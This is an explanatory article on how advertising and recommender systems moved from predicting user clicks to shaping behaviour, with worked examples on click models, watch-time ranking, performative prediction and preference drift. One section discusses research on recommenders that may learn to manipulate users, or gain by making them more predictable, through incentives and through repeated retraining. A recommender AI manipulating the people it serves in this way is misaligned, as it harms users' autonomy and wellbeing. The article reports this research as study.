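# How advertising and recommender systems moved from predicting users to shaping them

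## What it means to predict a user and what it means to shape one

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as the videos on YouTube's home page, the posts in an Instagram feed or the products a shop shows beside the one in the basket. Online advertising systems do much the same for ads. Recommenders began as forecasting tools. In GroupLens, a research project of the 1990s, readers of internet discussion groups rated articles from one to five, and the system estimated how each reader would rate articles they had not yet opened. *Human-centered recommender systems* (Konstan and Terveen, 2021) describes two similar projects from those years, one for music and one for films. All three were based on the assumption that accurate predictions would make good recommendations.

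Much of the worry today is about influence. Brown (2026) writes in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms affect which communities people join, what they feel and believe, and how they behave. This may be true, but it is a much bigger claim than saying a website can predict the next click, and it needs different evidence.

The systems changed in stages, and the dates are approximate. In the 2000s advertising systems ran on click models, which estimate the chance that a person will click an ad. From about 2012 large platforms moved to broader measures of use. YouTube, for instance, switched from ranking videos by expected clicks to ranking them by expected watch time, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). From about 2018 some platforms added reinforcement learning,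 which trains a system to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Since 2026 advertising has been moving into AI assistants. The older methods are still in use. The feed code published by X (2026), formerly Twitter, estimates the chance of a click alongside fourteen other reactions.

### What happens before the page loads

When a person opens the "For You" feed on X, the software first fetches their recent likes, replies and other actions, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers recent posts by those accounts and posts from the rest of the network. To find posts from the rest of the network, one neural network turns the person's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the person's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and posts the person has already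 seen.

For each post that remains, a larger network estimates the probability of each of fifteen reactions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read, a block and a report. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for hostile reactions such as blocks, and adds up the results. It lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score, shows the top ones and stores a record of the request. What the person does next is added to the history that the software fetches for the following request.

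*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the same basic sequence at Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms, pieced together from company posts, staff papers, journalism and leaked documents. It puts the shortlist of candidates at about 500 items. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes how the image-saving site's recommender cuts billions of items to roughly 1,000, which a second model then orders by the chance that the user will save them. Platforms use a shortlist because the better model is too slow to run on everything. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), this first stage favours recall over precision, meaning that it accepts many poor matches in order to miss few good ones. The ranking model can remove poor matches later, but it can't recover items that were left off the shortlist.

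Ads go through a parallel process, often on a separate system. *TwERC* (2023), a paper on Twitter's ads, describes narrowing billions of eligible items to a few thousand before a heavier model estimates engagement. On Instagram, advertisers first choose an audience by criteria such as age, place and interests. Every ad whose audience includes a given person then enters an auction, and the ad with the highest total value wins. This score combines the advertiser's bid, a measure of the ad's quality and an estimate of how likely the person is to take the action the advertiser wants, such as visiting a website or installing an app, so the highest bidder can lose. The estimates improve as people respond to the ad.

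### What the system is scored on

Someone has to decide what makes a good feed by choosing how much weight each predicted action gets, and that choice can change which post ranks first. In an illustrative formula from Thorburn and colleagues, a post's score is 1 times the probability of a like, plus 3 times that of a comment, 10 times that of a share and some other terms. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20 percent chance of a like, 2 percent of a comment and 0.5 percent of a share, while an angry political post has 5, 6 and 3 percent. With the other terms equal, the photo scores 0.31 and the political post 0.53, so the political post ranks higher even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. Reducing the weight on shares from 10 to 1 puts the photo slightly ahead, by 0.265 to 0.26.

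An objective is the quantity that training or tuning maximizes, and a feed has more than one. The models that estimate likes and comments are trained for accuracy. The weighted sum is tuned mostly for engagement, which means measured use, such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses the word more narrowly, for scores that depend only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Engineers like engagement in this sense because every post yields feedback at once, whereas nobody can trace next year's revenue back to one post. No large platform ranks on engagement alone, and the same sum usually includes penalties for suspected clickbait or fake accounts.

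A system's policy is the complete rule by which it chooses what to show, given what it knows about the person. Changing a weight changes the policy. To compare two policies, a company runs an A/B test, in which it gives users different versions of the product at random and compares their behaviour. Since only chance decides who gets which version, a difference too large for chance must come from the version. The metric the company uses to pick the winner is then one more objective, which takes priority over the others. According to Thorburn and colleagues, Google and LinkedIn have let software pick the weights to raise a single overriding metric such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back.

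### Prediction and intervention

Prediction is estimating what a person will do, and a system intervenes when it chooses what they see, which alters what they do. In the example of the photo and the political post, lowering the weight on shares changed which post came first in the person's feed, even though every prediction stayed the same.

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a forecast of rain does not affect the rain. Economists noticed this long before recommender systems existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) cites the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. The paper calls a prediction "performative" if it affects its own target. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely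 to watch it, which helps make the prediction true. A traffic forecast can make itself false, because drivers crowd onto the road that the service predicted would be clear. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the medical example of doctors who forecast an illness so that they can prevent it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a predictive model can therefore do well in two ways. Call the model now in use φ and its replacement θ. Write D(φ) for the behaviour that people produce while φ is running, and Risk for a model's average error. The error of the new model once it is in use is then:

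Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right measures how badly the new model fits people as they behave today. Reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket measures how much the error changes because the new model itself changes behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Suppose a viewer now watches football half the time and cooking half the time, and a crude model always predicts football. Its error is 0.5. Once that model runs the feed, it shows almost nothing but football, the viewer watches football nine times in ten, and the error drops to 0.1. The bracket is −0.4. The model became more accurate without learning anything about the viewer, and we can't tell from the viewing log whether the viewer likes football any more than before.

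A prediction can also be accurate and change nothing. Konstan and Terveen recall that their colleague John Riedl used to joke that he could build a supermarket recommender with a superb purchase rate by printing a sign that read "buy bananas and bread". Most shoppers buy those anyway, so the sign would be accurate but almost useless to the shopper and the shop.

Every working recommender both predicts users and influences them, because it has to show them something. Sorting systems into predictors and influencers therefore isn't useful. It is more useful to ask what a given system's objective rewards and how much of a person's life the system affects.

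### Four levels of influence

A system can shape a user's immediate choices, habits of use, tastes, or opinions and moods. Evidence that it shapes one of these is rarely evidence that it shapes another.

It is easy to test whether a recommender shapes users' choices. Suppose someone opens an app to answer a message, sees a recipe video at the top of the feed and watches it. To test whether the placement caused the viewing, the company can put the video at the top for a random half of users, leave it lower down for the rest, and compare the views. The effect of any single recommendation is usually small. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts the recommender picks for them, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and even on TikTok the figure is a little over 5 percent.

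A habit is a pattern that no single item explains, such as opening the app at every bus stop. Rising use over a year does not show that the recommender caused it. The app may have improved, or the person may have changed jobs and now have a longer commute. A test of habit has to compare visits and time spent between groups given different versions over weeks or months. The evidence is strongest if the difference persists after both groups return to the same version. Habits are also poor evidence of what people want on reflection. Brown borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people simply have and the desires they want to have. A person who scrolls for an hour every night and wishes they didn't has a desire to scroll that they don't want to have.

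Suppose a music service keeps adding jazz to the playlists of someone who grew up on pop, and two years later that person is buying tickets to jazz clubs. This would be a preference shift, a change in what a person wants or likes rather than in what the service plays them. Play counts cannot establish it, because the service picked the songs. The evidence has to come from outside the feed. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two recommenders and have them choose songs from a neutral menu before and after using it. Tastes also drift without a recommender's influence, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that it is unclear whether "without the recommender" should mean a random order, newest first, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all. The measured shift could differ depending on which baseline is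 used.

Changes in opinion and mood are harder still to measure. A reader whose feed fills with crime stories for a month may come to think that the town has become dangerous, or may just be in a bad mood. Clicks don't reveal either change, so researchers have to survey people randomly assigned to different feeds. For opinions, they should ask again some weeks later to check that the change wasn't a passing mood. Comparing heavy users with light users will not isolate a recommender's effects. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, warn that these effects are difficult to separate from those of what people themselves post, read and share across several platforms.

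### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that an algorithm manipulates its users may be making a claim about effect (it changes them), incentive (it would score better if it changed them) or intent (it has learned to change them on purpose). Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

A feed can affect people without optimizing for any objective. One that lists posts by date, with no model, can leave a reader angry on a day of bad news. Only evidence about people can establish such an effect. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes to recommender algorithms affect users' moods, beliefs and preferences, and they infer that current systems may already be capable of simple kinds of manipulation. The studies support a claim only about capability, because they show that a feed can influence people but not whether any system has learned to exploit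 this.

An incentive is a property of the objective and the setting, so a researcher can often demonstrate one theoretically. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has an incentive towards some behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. A recommender rewarded for engagement could gain by drawing a viewer into a long video series that they then feel they have to finish. According to one much-discussed argument, systems that maximise clicks gain by making people easier to predict. The size of the gain depends on how much power the platform has over its users. In *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), a firm with little such power can do no better than fit the data it already has, while a firm with a lot of it profits from steering its users. Personalisation increases this power and competition reduces it. Incentives to influence people can also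 be benign. Software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises gains by changing what the pupil believes about maths, which it must do to be useful.

Intent is the hardest of the three to show. A system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, or because training got stuck on a mediocre solution. Carroll and colleagues reserve "intent" for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective, and they stress that the word implies nothing about a mind. They discuss testing for intent by changing how a system's actions affect the world and seeing whether its policy adapts. If a recommender promotes certain videos because they shift users' tastes, it should stop when retrained on simulated users whose tastes never change.

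Outsiders can rarely try this on a real platform. X released its feed code in January 2026 without the trained model or the numerical weights on the fifteen reactions, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) in the trade publication PPC Land. In May, X added a small trained model that lets people run the code, but it differs greatly from the system that serves the public.

The purpose may also be the company's. If a team tries many designs and keeps whichever brings people back most often, the product can become more habit-forming although no model inside it plans anything. Carroll and colleagues raise the similar possibility that repeated retraining and tuning of ranking models could favour manipulative long-term strategies that raise profits, even if each model's objective covers only the immediate response.

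## How click prediction worked and how it came to train on its own effects

The click models of the 2000s grew out of the way search engines charged for ads. An advertiser paid only when somebody clicked its ad, so a search engine could fill its page with ads and earn nothing. To avoid that, it had to predict each ad's click-through rate (CTR), the share of showings that lead to a click, before showing the ad.

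### What an accurate prediction is worth

The expected revenue from showing an ad once is the price of a click multiplied by the predicted CTR. Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 per click for an ad with a predicted CTR of 1 percent, and another bids $0.50 for an ad with a predicted CTR of 5 percent. If each advertiser pays what it bids, the first ad is worth $0.020 per showing and the second $0.025, so the ad with the lower bid wins. Over a million showings, that ad brings in $25,000 instead of $20,000. If the model had predicted a CTR of 3 percent for the second ad, the first ad would have won and the search engine would have lost the extra $5,000.

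*Predicting Clicks* (Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, 2007), a study of Microsoft's search ads, reported that by 2007 most large search engines ranked ads mainly by expected revenue. Yahoo still ranked them by bid alone but planned to switch. Search advertising was already a large business, earning Google $1.63 billion in the third quarter of 2006.

The obvious way to estimate an ad's CTR is to divide its clicks by its showings, so 5 clicks in 100 showings gives an estimate of 5 percent. Because clicks are rare, this estimate is unreliable for ads with few showings. An ad with a true CTR of 5 percent needs 1,000 showings before the search engine can be even 85 percent confident that its estimate is within one percentage point. Advertisers were also adding new ads every day, and these had no click history.

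### How the models turned clicks into probabilities

Richardson and colleagues therefore predicted the CTR of a new ad from its features, such as the words in its title, the length of its web address and the CTRs of other advertisers' ads for similar searches. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature f a weight w, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

Z = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

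predicted CTR = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z))

The second line turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an ad's features add up to −3.5, which gives a predicted CTR of 2.9 percent. If the advertiser adds the word "official" and the model gives that word a weight of 0.5, the total rises to −3.0 and the prediction to 4.7 percent. The 0.5 is made up, but "official" did have one of the highest weights in the Microsoft model, and "quotes", "trial" and "deals" had some of the lowest.

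The researchers used more than a million ads from 10,000 advertisers and tested the model only on advertisers absent from its training data. It had about 30 percent less error than a baseline that gave every ad the average click-through rate (CTR). Two thirds of that improvement came from the CTRs of other ads for the same or related search terms. The advantage was temporary, because after about 100 views an ad's own record predicted its CTR nearly as well.

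To learn the weights, the software needs a measure of how wrong each prediction was. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe the system that Google used for its search ads, which relied on the logistic loss:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of a click, and y is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. With a prediction of 5 percent, the loss is about 0.05 without a click and 3.0 with one. The software adjusts the weights in proportion to p − y, so each showing without a click lowers the prediction a little and each click raises it a lot. If people click 5 times in 100 showings, the 95 reductions of 0.05 cancel the 5 increases of 0.95, and the prediction stays at 5 percent. Minimising this loss therefore pushes predictions towards the real click rate.

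Google's model had billions of weights and made predictions many billions of times a day. It trained continuously on new clicks and non-clicks, using each example once. Engineers checked its accuracy by comparing each prediction with the outcome before the model trained on that outcome.

They also checked whether the model was calibrated, meaning, for example, that people clicked about 4 percent of the time on ads with a predicted CTR of 4 percent. Overstating every CTR by half would not affect the ranking, but overstating only the CTRs of hotel ads would let those ads beat others that would have earned more. Google therefore added a step to correct the model's predictions. If ads with a predicted CTR of 4 percent got clicks only 3 percent of the time, this step would replace 4 with 3. McMahan and colleagues warn that nobody can theoretically guarantee the results without strong extra assumptions,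 because the system contains a feedback loop. A correction changes which ads win the auction, which changes the clicks engineers use to check the correction.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) described the company's click model at a time when Facebook had more than 750 million daily users and a million active advertisers. The model combined logistic regression with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and it outperformed either method alone by more than 3 percent. The choice of inputs mattered most, and the best inputs recorded the user's past behaviour or the ad's past performance. Fresher training data helped only slightly. Because people can click only on ads they see, Facebook's earlier choices had helped to produce the history that was most useful for predicting what a person would click.

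### Predicting a record that cannot change

Richardson and colleagues assumed that every ad has a true click-through rate (CTR), which its observed rate approaches over time, and they excluded ads that behaved inconsistently. This treats the CTR as a fact that exists before anyone predicts it. The rules of the Netflix Prize, the best-known recommender contest of those years, were based on the same assumption.

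Netflix published about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict a set of withheld ratings at least 10 percent more accurately than its own software did. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in September 2009 with an improvement of 10.06 percent. No team could improve its score by influencing customers, because they had already rated the films. Netflix's recommendations had probably affected which films people chose to rate, but that influence was already in the data and was the same for every contestant.

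A contestant could also submit any prediction and learn how wrong it was, but a live recommender's predictions can be checked only for the items it shows, because people can't respond to the others.

### Showing articles in order to learn about them

Suppose a news site's lead story has had 500 clicks in 10,000 showings, a CTR of 5 percent. An editor adds a new article that readers would click 8 percent of the time, but none of the first 20 readers clicks it, which has about a 19 percent chance of happening. A system that always shows the article with the highest estimated CTR will now permanently drop the new article, because its estimate is zero and the lead story's is 5 percent. More data would correct the error, but the system collects none once it stops showing the article.

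*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) addressed this problem for Yahoo's front page. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and a gambler can learn what it pays only by playing it. "Contextual" means that the system also uses information about the reader and the articles to choose which article to show.

One solution is to show a random article to a small share of visitors. Another is to add a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimated click rate. In a simple version, the bonus is α/√n, where n is the number of times the site has shown the article and α is a constant. If α is 0.5, the lead story scores 0.05 plus 0.005, or 0.055, and the new article scores 0 plus 0.112. The site therefore shows the new article again, and the article's bonus shrinks each time it is shown. Li and colleagues' algorithm, LinUCB, calculates a similar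 bonus for each combination of reader and article.

The researchers tested LinUCB on a log instead of on live visitors. For a week in May 2009, Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visits, which produced about 36 million events. The researchers ran LinUCB on each event in order and counted the result only when LinUCB selected the article Yahoo had shown. Because Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, the counted events were a fair sample of what LinUCB would have encountered on the live site.

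LinUCB got 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard method that explored at random and treated all readers alike. Most of this gain came from personalisation. A method that personalised its choices but explored at random gained 10.8 percent, while the uncertainty bonus without personalisation gained nothing. The bonus helped much more when data were scarce. When the algorithms could learn from only 1 percent of the events, the best version of LinUCB gained 20.1 percent, against 8.8 percent for the best personalised method with random exploration.

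A recommender that explores runs experiments as well as making predictions. It shows some readers an article with a lower predicted click rate so that it can choose better articles for later readers. Google's ad system also had to explore, as McMahan and colleagues explain, because it could not predict clicks accurately for ads with little data. But the Yahoo system's exploration was still meant to learn what readers would click, and its only objective was the next click. The replay test also assumed that visits were independent, so it could not have detected whether one day's articles changed what people clicked a week later.

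### The loop between a model and its data

Exploration reduces clicks, so companies limit it. Most training data then come from items that an earlier model had ranked highly. Microsoft had this problem with its ads. Those with more than 1,000 views had an average CTR over 40 percent higher than those with at least 100. Richardson and colleagues point out that the system would not have shown an ad so often if it had rated the ad poorly. Many of the ads it stopped showing were surely bad, but some may have been unlucky, like the news article with no clicks from its first 20 readers.

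This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's choices affect behaviour and that behaviour becomes its next training data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave it a general mathematical form in the paper that introduced performative prediction. They score a model by its average error once it is in use, the quantity that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later split into learning and steering. They call it the performative risk:

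PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Z is one record from D(θ), the behaviour that people produce while model θ is running, ℓ is the loss on that record, and E is the average. θ appears twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the behaviour used to score them. In the Netflix Prize, D did not depend on θ.

Companies usually deal with this by retraining. They fit a new model to the data that people produced under the old one, put it into use, collect more data and repeat. A model is stable if this process returns the same model again, and optimal if no other model would have a lower error once in use. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models can differ, using the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction.

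The same arithmetic works for a video site. Suppose 70 percent of football fans would click a certain video if the site's predictions had no effect. The site promotes videos with high predictions, so each percentage point above 50 in the prediction for fans raises their real click rate by 0.2 points. If the model predicts 70 percent, 74 percent of fans will click. The next model, trained on those clicks, predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent click. Retraining settles at 75 percent, where the model is stable because its prediction matches the click rate.

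If the site instead predicts 83.3 percent, only 76.7 percent of fans click, so the prediction is wrong by almost seven points. Yet its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. These averages assume that non-fans are a mirror image, with click rates as far below 50 percent as the fans' are above it. This is the optimal model, and its error is lower because the exaggerated prediction steers fans toward more uniform behaviour, which is easier to predict.

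Ordinary retraining leads to 75 percent rather than to that model, because each round takes the latest data as given and fits them as well as possible. Retraining changes what people do, but it doesn't search for changes that would lower the model's error. A company that instead tried several models on live users and kept whichever had the lowest error would tend to move towards the exaggerated prediction.

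Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function has a suitable shape and people's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the model. The stable model is then close to the optimal one. When these conditions fail, retraining may never settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result for generative models, which converge when trained on their own output if that output stays a small enough part of the training data.

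### Whether early luck lasts

A platform's influence may be strong. Hardt (2026) studies this case in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, and his results are more reassuring than the story of the unlucky news article. In his example, the time people spend watching a video has two parts. One depends on a stable quality of the video, and the other is β times the predicted watch time, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

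Suppose one video's quality is worth 4 minutes of watch time, another's is worth 2, and β is 0.5. The platform starts with the wrong predictions, 0 minutes for the better video and 20 for the worse one. Over three retrainings, the prediction for the better video rises from 0 to 4, 6 and then 7, and with more retraining it approaches 8. The prediction for the worse video falls from 20 to 12, 8 and then 6, and approaches 4. Half of the final watch time is due to promotion, but the better video ends up ahead, and the starting predictions no longer affect the result.

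If β is 1.5, each prediction causes more extra viewing than it forecast, and the predictions grow without limit. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions, a standard technique called regularisation, makes retraining converge again. The predictions then stay in the same two-to-one ratio as the videos' quality.

These results depend on two assumptions that a real platform may violate. The platform must keep showing every video at least some of the time, which did not happen with the unlucky news article. Promotion must also work equally well on all videos to produce the two-to-one ratio. Hardt's equations allow β to differ between videos, which can change their order. If β is 0.8 for the worse video and 0.5 for the better one, their watch times settle at 10 and 8 minutes. Retraining would then favour the video that responds more to promotion. The platform could not detect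 this from a log of watch times, because its predictions would be perfectly accurate.

### What happens if tastes drift

In all these examples people change what they watch, but their tastes stay the same. Other models let tastes change too, including one by Facebook researchers in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021). They assumed that people's preferences drift slightly towards recommended items they already like and away from those they don't. The recommender adjusts its choices to the new preferences, which moves the preferences again. Without outside intervention the preferences never settle, even if the drift is mild. A slight preference for one category can lead to feeds with more and more of it, which the researchers call preference amplification.

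In simulations with synthetic and real datasets, the probability of liking an item moved towards 1 if the person liked it at the start and towards 0 if they didn't. The effect was stronger when the recommender stuck to its highest-scoring items than when it chose more randomly. Harmful content could spread in the same way, because someone who liked it at the start received more of it over time, even if it was rare overall.

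Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how much follows from the drift assumption. They represent a person's tastes as an arrow p and an item as an arrow q. The product p·q measures how much the person likes the item, from −1 to 1. After each recommendation the tastes move to:

p + η(p·q)q

where η is a small number that sets the speed of change. The model then rescales the arrow to its original length. If the person likes the item, p turns towards q, and if they dislike it, p turns away. Suppose someone barely likes an item, with a score of 0.1, and η is also 0.1. After 24 recommendations of the same item the score is 0.7, and after 50 it is above 0.99. In this world a recommender needs no skill, since it can pick anything that the person slightly likes and repeat it until they love it.

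Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and this boredom pushes in the opposite direction. They also review simulations in which feedback loops led to echo chambers, or to popular items crowding out the rest. In another simulation, users had limited knowledge of what they would enjoy, and their recommendations became more alike. The results of all these simulations depend on assumptions about how people behave. Dean and Morgenstern also prove that, with a varied enough catalogue, a recommender in their model can mix items so that a person's tastes stay roughly where they started, so even strong drift need not end in amplification.

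Bhagat and colleagues also report an experiment in which a real video platform ranked borderline nudity lower for users who had consistently seen a lot of it. These users saw less of it, and their overall engagement rose by 2 percent. The recommender had apparently been showing them more of it than they wanted. This is evidence that a feed can overreact to clicks, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone's tastes had drifted.

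### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

A feedback loop is hard to observe on a real platform, because the company would have to disturb it at random and then watch both the users and the recommender. A large Chinese short-video platform did roughly this in 2022, though for another purpose. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

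The platform, which has over 400 million daily users, wanted people to watch less late at night. It had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. From April 29 to May 6, it randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to a treatment group. If one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender raised the scores of the sleep videos until one appeared in the feed. Each person got at most one boosted video, in a feed of about 400 videos a day. The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18 percent of the treated users received a sleep video, compared with 2 percent of the control users.

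During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75 percent higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18 percent higher. These averages include the many treated users who never received a sleep video. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93 percent among people who received one only because of the boost. The effects outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

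Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. In their account, it had been showing some users too little celebrity content to have much chance of detecting that they liked it. The sleep videos acted as forced exploration, much like the random articles on Yahoo's front page. When users responded, the recommender updated its estimates of what they liked, and their feeds improved.

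In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations that went to gaming videos was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group. Anime and sports also gained share, while books, cars and news lost it. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had already been watching. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed does not control, did not change, though it would probably have risen if the sleep videos had simply made people fonder of the app.

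Other parts of the evidence fit less well. Use rose most during the campaign, when the recommender had had the least time to learn, although it may have updated within the week. Treated users also became more likely to watch whatever the feed offered, including videos in categories with little connection to celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within each category, but acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out an advertising effect. More late-night viewing could also have changed the mix of videos by itself, if people watch different things at that hour. If their account is right, the change should have been largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates had that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

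If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender became better at predicting tastes that people already had, and this alone kept them up later. The experiment can't establish that, because every treated user had a recommender that could learn from the campaign. A more direct test would exclude the campaign week from the training data for a random half of the treated users. If their late-night viewing stayed high anyway, the cause would be a change in the users.

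## How the target changed from clicks to engagement

A click comes too early to measure whether someone liked a video. Viewers decide to click after seeing only the title and thumbnail, so a system that ranks by predicted clicks favors the videos with the most tempting titles and thumbnails. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with news at the Chinese company Tencent, where readers open stories with misleading headlines and quickly leave. A more accurate click model doesn't help, because it is better at finding whatever attracts clicks, including misleading headlines.

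### YouTube's switch to watch time

YouTube later illustrated the problem with the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match in 2011. The fan clicks a video whose thumbnail suggests match footage, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next two recommendations turn out to be more fans talking. Measured by clicks, this result is better than finding the highlights on the first try, because the fan clicked more videos.

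Some uploaders exploited this. The best known were the "Reply Girls", and WNYC Studios ran a radio segment on how they gamed the recommendations. YouTube mentioned "cleavage thumbnails" when it explained why it had stopped ranking for views.

In March 2012, YouTube announced that time watched would matter more in choosing related and recommended videos, though clicks would still count. Its announcement, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), compared counting clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had flipped past it while changing channels. YouTube later made the same change to its search results.

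Views fell by about 20 percent in one day. The engineering director Cristos Goodrow told Business Insider, "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" Viewers' tastes are very unlikely to have changed overnight, so the drop is a rough measure of how many clicks the old ranking had been producing. YouTube said that time spent watching rose immediately and kept rising, but gave no figure.

YouTube's reasons were partly commercial. People were watching over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and the company wanted to become "the most important media in more people's lives". More viewing also meant more advertising revenue for video creators. YouTube assumed that the extra viewing meant viewers were happier.

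Some uploaders responded at once by making their videos shorter so that more viewers would finish them, and others made theirs longer to collect more minutes of viewing. YouTube told both groups they had misunderstood, because it was rewarding a video's contribution to the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next.

On WNYC, Goodrow compared the new system to a camera shop that asks customers how much they liked a camera after buying it, instead of reporting which camera sold best. The comparison is a little generous, because watch time measures how long people watched a video, which isn't quite the same as how much they liked it.

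### How a click model can predict minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) is the best-known description of how YouTube predicted watch time. The ranking model was a neural network, but its last step was logistic regression, as in click prediction. To predict watch time instead of clicks, the engineers changed how much each training example counted. An example in which the viewer didn't click the video had a weight of one, and an example in which the viewer did click had a weight equal to the time spent watching.

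In logistic regression, the total Z sets the odds of a click, meaning the probability p of a click divided by the probability of no click:

p / (1 − p) = e^Z

Suppose the site shows a video N times and gets k clicks and W minutes of viewing in total. During training, each showing without a click pushes the prediction down in proportion to p. Each click pushes it up in proportion to 1 − p, multiplied by the minutes watched. The prediction settles where the two forces balance:

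W(1 − p) = (N − k)p

Rearranging gives the odds that the model learns:

p / (1 − p) = W / (N − k)

If N showings produce k clicks and a total watch time of W, the average watch time per showing is W / N. The model learns odds of W / (N − k). Most showings get no click, so N − k is close to N, and the learned odds are close to the expected watch time per showing. To rank videos, the system computes these odds as e^Z, where Z is the model's raw output, and doesn't convert them to a probability.

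Suppose the site shows two videos 1,000 times each. A misleading one gets 60 clicks, and viewers watch for an average of 1 minute, for a total of 60 minutes. An honest one gets 20 clicks and an average of 5 minutes, for a total of 100 minutes. The misleading video has three times the CTR, but the honest one ranks first because it has higher odds, calculated as minutes watched divided by showings without a click. Its odds are 100/980, or 0.102, compared with 60/940, or 0.064, for the misleading video. Both estimates are close to the true averages of 0.100 and 0.060 minutes per showing.

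The approximation fails when clicks are common. A blog post, *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, tests it on simulated data. With one click per thousand showings, the learned odds matched the average watch time to within about 0.1 percent. With clicks on half of the showings, the learned odds were 12.6 when the true average was 6.3. They doubled because the odds equal the true average divided by 1 − k/N, the share of showings without a click. The error therefore favours the videos that people click most, even though the method was meant to stop clickbait. Apps that play videos automatically may have no click to count. According to the post, such platforms have adapted the method by using a rarer event, such as watching past a certain point.

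Other engineers have dropped the click model and predicted viewing time directly. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) does this with a loss function suited to data that are mostly zeros with occasional large values. Its stated aim is to maximize revenue through viewing time, which is more direct than YouTube's statements in 2012. In an online A/B test, the method increased both viewing time and revenue.

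### Adding up predicted actions

Watch time is a poor target for a feed of photos, links and short posts, because someone can read a friend's news in three seconds and care a lot about it. Social platforms therefore rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, which can put an angry political post above a holiday photo.

In a made-up example, post A has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment, while post B has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a comment. If likes and comments both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.09. If a comment is worth 15 likes, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.65. B ranks higher whenever a comment is worth more than 5 likes, and the data don't show whether it should be worth more or less than that.

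The weights also affect what authors write. If adding a provocative question to post A raises the chance of a comment from 1 to 4 percent, the post's score rises from 0.24 to 0.36 with a comment weight of 4, and from 0.35 to 0.80 with a weight of 15. Authors can learn what works by watching which posts do well, without seeing the formula.

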